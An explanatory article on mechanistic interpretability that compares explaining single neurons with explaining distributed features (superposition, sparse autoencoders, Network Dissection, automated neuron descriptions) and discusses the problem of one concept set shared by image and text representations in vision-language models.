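# Explaining neural networks by single neurons or by distributed features, and the problem of one concept set for images and text

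## Neurons, features and models that read images and text

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers that govern these steps, often billions of numbers, are set by training rather than by a programmer, and training doesn't explain how the finished network works. Interpretability research tries to explain this. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a kind of reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. The choice of parts matters a lot. Some researchers try to explain single neurons, and others try to explain features that each spread over many neurons. Networks that accept both images and text are harder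 to explain through concepts, because the explanation has to work for both pictures and words.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called its activation vector, and passes it on. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, and its activation is the number at that coordinate for a given input. The nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). This means that each layer computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a piece of an image.

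Three numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a layer has three neurons. A photograph of a baseball lying on grass produces the activation vector (2, 1, 3), and a photograph of a bus produces (2, 2, 0). The first neuron outputs 2 both times, so it cannot tell the pictures apart. The third neuron does better, 3 against 0, but suppose it also responds to a bare lawn, which produces (0, 1, 1). Now take a weighted mix of all three: half of the first, minus half of the second, plus half of the third. The baseball photograph gives 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The bus gives 0, and so does the lawn. The weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) are a direction in the layer's activation space, and in this made-up layer that direction picks out baseballs while no single neuron does. (A neuron is itself a direction, the special case with a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the rest.)

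One can also build the vectors in this example from features. If "baseball" contributes (1, 0, 1) to the layer, "vehicle" contributes (1, 1, 0) and "grass" contributes (0, 1, 1), then the baseball photograph is two parts baseball plus one part grass, which adds up to (2, 1, 3), and the bus is two parts vehicle. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose that networks generally work this way. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. They add that this claim isn't trivial and that a network could in principle store information in a less convenient way. Every neuron in the example is polysemantic, because it takes part in two unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron would respond to only one. The example has as many dimensions as features, but real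 layers may hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues loosely define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. Defining it as any function of the input, which they also consider, would be too broad, because it would include mixtures such as "cat plus car" that nobody would call fundamental. Defining it as a property that people understand would be too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structure may rely on a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. For most purposes, it is enough to call a feature a direction that one takes to represent one property of the input, and a concept a property that a person can name or recognise, such as "baseball". Whether a given feature matches any concept then has to be investigated.

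A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps a running sum that every layer adds to, called the residual stream. It also has blocks called MLPs, which apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. That function makes the axes inside an MLP special, and Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. They argue, for word embeddings, that one could apply an invertible linear map to the coordinates, reverse it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model whose individual coordinates are entirely different. They therefore reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes, though many authors use it for any coordinate of a layer.

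### How a unit gets its meaning

A "unit" is whatever part of a network a researcher has chosen to explain. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines it as any single number determined by the network's input, such as a neuron's activation, the value of the activations along a direction, or the output of one of the learned units described below. These units have no labels, so researchers must infer their meanings from evidence.

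The easiest evidence to gather is the set of inputs that activate the unit most. Researchers run the network over a large collection of images or texts, keep the examples with the highest activations, and look for what they share. If the top twenty pictures all show baseballs, "baseball" is a reasonable hypothesis, but it may be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues warn that arbitrarily chosen directions often seem to have a plausible meaning too. They cite a result from Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, a language model from 2018, in which annotators read very different meanings into the same direction depending on which data set the examples came from.

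A different test, called ablation, is to remove the unit and see how the output changes. Removing a unit usually means setting its activation to zero or, in mean ablation, to its average over a data set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the average, since zero can be a value that the rest of the network rarely meets. Ablation also works on networks that produce images. *Network Bending* describes experiments that removed single units from an image generator and ran an object detector on the results to identify units tied to particular parts of a scene.

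Evidence from top examples and from ablation may not agree. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) starts from an earlier finding that removing units that respond selectively to one class from an image classifier did not seem to hurt overall accuracy more than removing other units. So a unit can respond selectively to dogs even though the network's overall accuracy barely depends on it.

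Finally, researchers can amplify the unit, which they call steering. They raise a neuron's activation, or add a multiple of a direction to the activation vector, and observe how the output changes. Arora and colleagues do this with questions that require a language model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They find small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step, and changing those neurons' activations changes the answer. Both ablation and steering can push the network into conditions unlike anything in its training, where its behavior may reveal little about normal operation.

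Top examples show what activates a unit, while ablation and steering show what effect the unit has. Sharkey and colleagues prefer explanations that cover both, and much of the disagreement over neurons and features comes from researchers weighting the two differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, somebody has to find the directions, and a layer has infinitely many candidates. The most popular tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild another network's activation vectors from a few ingredients at a time, while the network under study stays fixed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. With slightly simpler letters than theirs, for an activation vector x:

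z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, with b and c as learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The result, z, is usually much longer than x. The decoder D then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original vector. Training minimizes a loss that adds the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂, to a penalty on the total size of the entries in z, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes most entries to exactly zero on any one input, which is why the method is called "sparse".

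Each entry of z is a latent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes the two sets of weights attached to each latent. A row of the encoder determines when the latent activates, and a column of the decoder, called the latent's decoder direction, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Together, the decoder columns form the dictionary.

Suppose the decoder for the three-neuron layer has the columns (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) for baseball, vehicle and grass. The encoder has the matching rows, such as (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) for baseball, and the offsets are zero. The photograph of the ball on grass, (2, 1, 3), then produces latents of 2, 0 and 1. The decoder rebuilds the vector exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero, and the penalty is 3λ. The example also shows a defect of the penalty. Making the baseball and grass latents slightly smaller lowers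 the loss a little, so training biases the active latents downwards.

Gao and colleagues avoid that bias with a different rule, Top-K. The encoder keeps the K largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the loss no longer needs a penalty. With K = 2, the toy photograph is still reconstructed perfectly. With K = 1, only the baseball latent stays active, the reconstruction is (2, 0, 2), and the squared error is 2. Top-K lets a researcher set the number of active latents instead of searching for a λ that produces it, and Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. Top-K is still in use, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applies it to the reasoning of language models.

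Real dictionaries are much larger than this one. Gao and colleagues trained their largest, with 16 million latents, on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. About 7 percent of its latents were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating. In their experiments without measures to prevent this, the share reached 90 percent.

The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that sparse features will tend to be meaningful, in the sense that one can describe them briefly in ordinary language, and *Position* (2025) reports that in practice they often are. But a person or another model still has to supply the description, using the same kinds of evidence as for any other unit. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists the inputs that maximise a latent and interventions along its decoder direction. These descriptions can also mislead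 in the same ways. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method rated the explanation "stop" highly, although it also covers a great many cases in which the unit does not activate.

The field's terms are easy to confuse. Sharkey and colleagues note that "latent" has come into use because "feature" already has several meanings, but other papers call latents "neurons". For instance, *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "neurons" for the units in its autoencoder's hidden layer, and matches each one to a concept. These units are latents in a second network, trained after the model under study, so finding that they are easy to interpret doesn't show that the model's own neurons are too.

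A neuron is part of the model's computation and needs no extra training. A latent requires a second round of training and belongs to an approximation of that computation, but it can point in any direction, including ones that no neuron lines up with. Arora and colleagues say that researchers in their field generally believe neurons are not an interpretable basis for analysis, and they dispute this. The choice between explaining neurons and explaining distributed features may depend on whether one mainly wants units that people can understand or units that carry the model's computation, and it isn't obvious that these are the same units.

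### Models that take images and text

A vision-language model, or VLM, accepts both images and text. Most of the ones that interpretability researchers have studied are either contrastive or generative.

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two separate encoders, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear map into a shared space, so pictures and captions both become vectors with the same number of coordinates, called embeddings. The model compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the lengths of both vectors. For the baseball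 and bus vectors above, that gives 6 / (√14 × √8), or about 0.57. CLIP first rescales every embedding to length 1, so only the multiplying and adding remain, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes.

A training batch of N image-text pairs gives N² combinations of an image with a text, of which N are real pairs and N² − N are mismatched. The loss pulls the embeddings of real pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step contrasted 32,768 real pairs with more than a billion mismatched ones. The model processes images and text separately until it compares their finished embeddings. A photograph of a baseball has to be closer to its own caption than to the others, but the two embeddings don't have to coincide.

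A generative VLM writes text about an image. The standard simple example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) and which reuses CLIP's image encoder. The encoder divides a picture into patches, 576 of them in the version that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes, and computes a vector for each. In the original design, a single matrix then converts each patch vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, go into the language model's input alongside the tokens of the user's question, and the model generates an answer one token at a time. Unlike the question's tokens, visual tokens have no entries in the model's vocabulary.

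Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. In the first, they trained only the matrix connecting the image encoder to the language model, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they also trained the language model, using 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. So most of what LLaVA's language model contains comes from text alone, learned before it was trained on images.

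Alibaba's Qwen-VL models follow the same plan with more steps. Qwen2.5-VL joins groups of four neighbouring patches into one token, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the resulting vectors as entering the language model like the embedding of any other token. In its successor, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), features from three depths of the image encoder also feed directly into the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 drops that arrangement, as *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes, and its training mixes text, images and video from the start.

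The description of multimodal models as an image encoder attached to a finished language model is becoming outdated. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a shift towards models that integrate the modalities (the kinds of input) from the start, some of which process everything in a single network and a single embedding space. An explanation that relies on the boundary between encoder and language model may not transfer to these models.

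Generative models like LLaVA are trained to give correct answers, and no term in the loss compares a picture of a baseball with the word "baseball". Any agreement between the two inside the language model is a by-product of training, which Shen and colleagues call implicit alignment. They want to inspect this agreement concept by concept, partly because its failures may help explain why a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. If a description mentions a bat that isn't in the photograph, for example, it would help to know whether "bat" was already active in the visual tokens or appeared only in the text.

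Such a check needs one list of concepts for both images and text. If one sparse autoencoder is trained on image activations and another on text activations, nothing ties their latents together, so latent 17 may mean "baseball" in one and "rain" in the other. Training a single autoencoder on both kinds of activation may not fix this, because image and text vectors tend to occupy different regions of the space (the modality gap). The same concept may then activate one latent when it appears as a picture and another when it appears as a word (a modality split). Shen and colleagues seek what they call a unified concept set, a list on which each entry has the same meaning for image and text activations. Whether one such list can describe a model's internal states, and how much of those states it would leave out, is a separate question from the choice between neurons and features.

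## The case for explaining single neurons

The simplest argument for explaining neurons is that they are already in the model. Researchers don't have to choose the size and sparsity of a second network, or assume that its latents match what the model uses.

Arora and colleagues, who defend neurons as units for language models, also object that learned dictionaries only approximate the model. In the toy layer, the three neurons' activations for the baseball photograph make up the whole vector, (2, 1, 3). The autoencoder that kept only one latent rebuilt it as (2, 0, 2), leaving a remainder of (0, 1, 1). The model's later layers use that remainder, but no active latent accounts for it. In this example the remainder corresponds to the grass, but Arora and colleagues describe the error terms in real models as uninterpretable. They add that applying learned units throughout a model's training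 takes extra computation, while every saved copy of the model already includes its neurons.

A complete set of parts isn't enough for an explanation, though. The pixel values of a photograph are also complete, but listing them wouldn't be a useful description of the picture. The case for neurons also needs a reason to expect meaningful properties to correspond to single neurons rather than to arbitrary mixtures of them.

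### The privileged basis

That reason is the nonlinearity. Suppose two neurons receive the values (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, the same point has the coordinates (1.41, 0). Neither is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). If the layer had only multiplied its input by a matrix, the next matrix could have undone the rotation, and both networks would have computed the same function.

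This makes the axes inside an MLP a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues, following 2021 work by Elhage and others, add that the architecture therefore makes features more likely to align with those axes.

Within a transformer, the argument applies only inside an MLP, right after the nonlinearity. A second matrix then mixes those activations (14,336 per layer in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B) into the MLP's output, which Arora and colleagues note has no privileged basis. They suspect that neurons have looked worse than they are because earlier comparisons with autoencoders used MLP outputs as the neurons. Elhage and colleagues argued that the residual stream has no privileged basis either, and similar reasoning applies to CLIP's shared space. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of a CLIP embedding to be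 more meaningful than any other direction.

Even inside an MLP, the nonlinearity only encourages features to align with single neurons. It makes the neurons' axes different from other directions, but it doesn't guarantee that training will put "baseball" on one of them.

### Network Dissection

Early evidence weighed against explaining networks by single neurons. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single units in image classifiers were no more interpretable than random combinations of units. That study relied on judgment to assess interpretability, whereas *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured it.

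They studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights across a picture. A "unit" in such a network produces a whole map of activations, one for each position, and most papers call it a neuron. For concepts they assembled Broden, a collection of images with labelled regions for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colors. They run every image through the network and find, for each unit k, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. They then enlarge the activation map to the size of the picture and keep the area above the threshold. If M_k(x) is that area in picture x, and L_c(x) is the area with the label c, the score is

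IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where both sums run over the images. IoU stands for "intersection over union", the shared area divided by the combined area. The unit gets the label with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues used this measure to test whether the axes matter. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier that they had trained to recognize places, and applied a random rotation to the activations, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, because a network that reverses the rotation and continues as before gives identical answers. The new coordinates matched 80 percent fewer concepts than the old ones, though they should have matched about as many if most directions were meaningful. The number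 of matched concepts fell as the angle of rotation grew.

This is good evidence that training had placed concepts on or near the axes of that layer. But the experiment compares neurons only with random directions, not with directions found by a search, such as those an autoencoder supplies. The alignment also depends on how one trains the network. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, reduced it significantly, and Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily. Networks that learned to color grey photographs had almost no color detectors.

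Widening the layer to 768 units produced many more distinct detectors, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units didn't add significantly more. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network may have reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that the task only needs a limited number of concepts. The list of labels may also have limited the count, since a unit can't match a concept that isn't on the list.

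### What "dog neuron" leaves out

Suppose that Network Dissection labels a unit "dog" using a small data set of two million pixels, so the unit's mask covers 10,000 of them. Dogs fill 30,000 pixels, and 6,000 of those lie inside the mask. Together, the mask and the dogs cover 34,000 pixels, so the score is 6,000/34,000, or about 0.18, which is more than four times the cut-off.

Yet 40 percent of the mask lies on something other than a dog, and 80 percent of the dog pixels lie outside the mask. The second figure is partly an artefact of the threshold. A mask of 10,000 pixels can't cover 30,000 pixels of dog, so even a unit that responded to dogs and nothing else could score at most one third. (This helps to explain why a cut-off as low as 0.04 isn't absurd.)

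The first figure is more of a problem. Suppose 3,000 of the other mask pixels lie on horses, which fill 12,000 pixels in the data set. "Horse" then scores 3,000/19,000, or about 0.16, which is also above the cut-off, but the unit gets only the highest-scoring label. Bau and colleagues found a unit in another classifier, GoogLeNet, that activates on both horses and dogs.

The label also covers only the strongest 0.5 percent of activations, and it does not describe their effect. The unit might raise the probability of "kennel", lower the probability of "office", or make almost no difference.

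Network Dissection is also limited to the concepts in Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can match an understandable concept and still score badly because Broden lacks that concept. Sometimes the unit gets the nearest available label instead. In one case a person described a unit as detecting horizontal lines, and Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". If our dog unit really responds to short brown fur, "dog" may be the closest label in Broden.

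### Formulas instead of single labels

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the overlap score but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For the invented dog unit, "dog OR horse" overlaps the mask on 9,000 pixels, out of a combined area of 43,000. Its score is about 0.21, higher than either label scores alone.

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. They keep the ten best single concepts, extend each with one more concept, keep the ten best results, and repeat. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene classifier. The average score rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of that improvement is almost automatic, since a longer formula has more freedom to fit, but the formulas can also correct a label.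 Network Dissection labeled one unit a bullring detector. The longer formulas included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts and excluded football fields, and the unit's score rose from 0.05 to 0.17. The unit detects sports fields, and "bullring" was the closest single concept available.

A formula with several ORs doesn't settle whether a neuron has one meaning or many. "Dog OR horse" could describe a detector of four-legged animals or a neuron with two unrelated functions. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination and 31 percent were polysemantic. This can be hard to judge when the concepts share a feature that is easy to miss. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails, a feature Broden has no label for. An automatic count of unrelated words would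 have classified that neuron as polysemantic, though its formula would have looked simple if Broden had included the label.

They also tried the method on a language task, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They found a neuron with a crude rule that is useful to know about: it pushed the network towards "contradiction" when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't. In this network, the easier a neuron was to explain, the less accurate the network was on inputs that activated the neuron (a correlation of −0.60). A neuron may be easy to explain because it implements a bad shortcut. In the image classifier, by contrast, the network was more accurate on inputs that activated easily explained neurons (a correlation of 0.31).

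Later work has tried to improve the search and the labels. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) treats it as an open question whether better formulas exist, because a beam search may miss the best one and a complete search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human annotations with ones that a model produces, so a user can add a concept such as "vertical rails" and run the search again, but the user still has to think of the concept. The approach is also hard to apply more widely because it needs images with marked regions and, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, mainly suits convolutional networks.

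### Explanations in free text

A language model can write an explanation without a list of concepts. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. GPT-4 is given the texts that activate a neuron most, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 is given only that explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

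The dog neuron shows what such a score means. Suppose its real activations on the five words of "The dog chased a horse" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 6. Someone who has read the explanation "dogs" predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two is about 0.75, although the explanation misses the horse entirely.

Very few explanations in the real experiment did that well. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7 percent, scored above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49). In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI concedes that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. It suggests that some neurons may represent many distinct concepts, or single concepts that people have no words for. The explanations therefore leave much of the neurons' activity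 unaccounted for, even though the full set of neurons leaves nothing out.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain. They started from random directions in one layer and alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, while the neurons in that layer scored 0.147. The comparison favors the directions, because the search optimized them for the same score used to evaluate them. Still, it shows that the layer contains directions that GPT-4 can explain far better than a typical neuron, a possibility that the random rotations in Network Dissection could not rule out.

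High scores were unreliable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They generated sentences that fitted each explanation and collected sentences that activated the neuron. Only 64 percent of the words and phrases that fitted an explanation activated its neuron, and only half of those that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

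Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong explanation can get a high score. A neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about half a percent, so the wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score. They also replaced a neuron's activation in prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" with its value from a prompt with a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the concepts in the explanations affected the output through these neurons.

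Bills and colleagues had proposed a score that would have caught some of this. To compute it, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. The score took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on correlation. OpenAI's example of what correlation misses is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help the model count sentences, and "activates on full stops" fits both.

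Other researchers adopted the method anyway, and not only for neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to the latents of sparse autoencoders, where one public collection would need tens of millions of explanations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Their main change was to generate 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and keep the one that best predicted its activations on new text. For one neuron, an early set of candidates ranged from a vague phrase about technical information, which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The work cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

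On a sample of 100 neurons, the descriptions averaged 0.61, slightly above a human expert's. That score depends heavily on the model making the predictions. Choi and colleagues had trained theirs on similar descriptions, and with a general-purpose model instead, the average fell to 0.38. They warn that a trained predictor may learn to use patterns in a description that a person wouldn't understand. Like Network Dissection's labels, their descriptions are also based mostly on the strongest activations. They cover what a neuron responds to but not how the model uses it.

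The Llama descriptions also complicate the idea of one label per neuron, because Llama's neurons can have negative as well as positive activations. Choi and colleagues therefore wrote a description for each sign. One neuron is strongly negative on places around Seattle and strongly positive on phrases like "east coast". It may well track a single property, but a person looking only at the positive examples would miss its response to Seattle.

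Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that activate on text with no connection to the Bible. They see this as a possible reason to keep monitoring neurons rather than give up on them, because when several concepts share a neuron and it activates for the wrong one, some of the model's errors may begin there.

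## The case for explaining features spread over many neurons

Researchers who prefer distributed features expect mixed neurons, like Llama's "bible" neurons, to be common. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, but the model can write about far more people, places, words and pieces of code. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some concepts have to share neurons, and better neuron labels won't separate those concepts. Researchers then have to explain each concept's pattern across the layer.

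Two concepts can share a neuron and still be distinguishable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That neuron's activation alone doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. But if cat faces also activate a second neuron and car fronts a third, the next layer can use the pattern across all three to distinguish them. So the argument depends on how many patterns a layer can hold before they interfere with each other.

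### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent three features: dog, bus and piano. There are only two perpendicular axes, so we place the features 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine:

dog = (1, 0)

bus = (−0.5, 0.87)

piano = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, then apply ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

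| Features present | Dot products (dog, bus, piano) | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| dog and bus | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

With only a dog present, the layer recovers all three values exactly. With a dog and a bus, it gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. With all three, the directions cancel and the layer recovers none of the values.

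How well this layout works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present in a fraction p of the inputs, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. An alternative is to give dog and bus an axis each and drop the piano, always guessing its average value, p. The error is then p(1 − p). If each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the alternative. If each is present one time in a hundred, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, which is 65 times larger. The two errors are equal when p is one third.

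The ReLU also matters, because without it a lone dog would also read as −0.5 of a bus and −0.5 of a piano. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear model never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, because the interference always adds at least as much error as storing the extra feature removes. With a ReLU, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active.

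Three directions in a plane cannot all be nearly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold a huge number of features with only slight interference between any two.

### What small networks learn

The triangle shows only that superposition can work. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces it, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it to a shorter vector h = Wx, and estimates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

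With 20 features and five dimensions, networks trained on dense data represented only the five most important features. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and switched abruptly from one layout to another.

In larger networks with 400 equally important features, Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature had to itself. For a feature with direction w, this share is |w|² divided by the sum of the squared dot products of all the features, including w itself, with w's unit vector. The dog feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so three such features fill two dimensions. In the trained networks, features clustered at exactly this value, at one half for opposite pairs, and at other fractions that correspond to tetrahedra and pentagons. They suspect that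 some of this regularity is specific to their toy model.

Those networks have no nonlinearity in the compressed layer, so they have no privileged basis. When Elhage and colleagues added a nonlinearity to that layer, in a network with ten features and five neurons, many neurons became monosemantic on dense data and polysemantic on sparse data. At some levels of sparsity, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. This helps explain why Network Dissection could find clear detectors in the same kind of network that contains units for unrelated things. It also means that superposition doesn't rule out monosemantic neurons.

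The toy networks could compute in superposition as well as store information. They learned to calculate the absolute values of more features than they had neurons for. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

The conditions of this demonstration were favourable, because the experimenters built the data from sparse, separate features, which gave the network a correct list to store. Extending the result to real networks assumes that photographs and sentences are also made of such features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over.

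### Directions from labelled examples

If a concept is a direction, researchers can find it from examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this method for image classifiers as TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". A researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activation vectors in one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations from the striped pictures.

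The researcher then tests whether the network's answer depends on that direction. For each of many zebra pictures, the researcher calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which it would. This test matters because in a layer with thousands of dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two small sets of pictures, whether or not the network uses the difference.

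The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts TCAV with heat maps that show which pixels affected an answer. If a network labels someone a doctor, a heat map may highlight the face or the coat. TCAV can test whether the concept "woman" affected the label, even if the network wasn't trained to recognize that concept.

But TCAV can only test for concepts that someone has already thought of, such as stripes or gender. It can't list the other concepts a layer represents.

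### Dictionaries for language models

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts. Bricken and colleagues applied them to a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096 latents.

They preferred this simple method to more powerful ways of fitting a dictionary because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

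One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found activates on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the latent and 98 percent of those that activate it strongly. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. Bricken and colleagues also checked the twenty examples that most strongly activate each of the layer's 512 neurons, and found only one example with Arabic. A researcher who examined the neurons this way would probably never learn that the model represents Arabic script.

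The neuron that best matches this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. That fits the toy networks, where the features that interfered with each other tended to be ones that rarely occur together. A passage is seldom in both Arabic and Korean, so these languages can share neurons with little interference.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether the model uses the patterns that the autoencoder finds. They could check this because the autoencoder is trained only on the MLP's activations, not on what the model does with them afterwards. When they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also trained an autoencoder on a transformer with shuffled weights. Many of this autoencoder's latents responded to single tokens, and most of the rest made no sense to the researchers. So the richer latents depend on what the model learned,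 not only on the text.

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic latent partly because it was easy to test, but a broader comparison also favored the dictionary. An annotator who didn't know which units were latents and which were neurons found the latents much easier to interpret. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 21 percent as much as removing the MLP would, so the dictionary preserved 79 percent of the layer's benefit. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues advise caution with these figures, since the last few percent may depend on a very large number of rare features.

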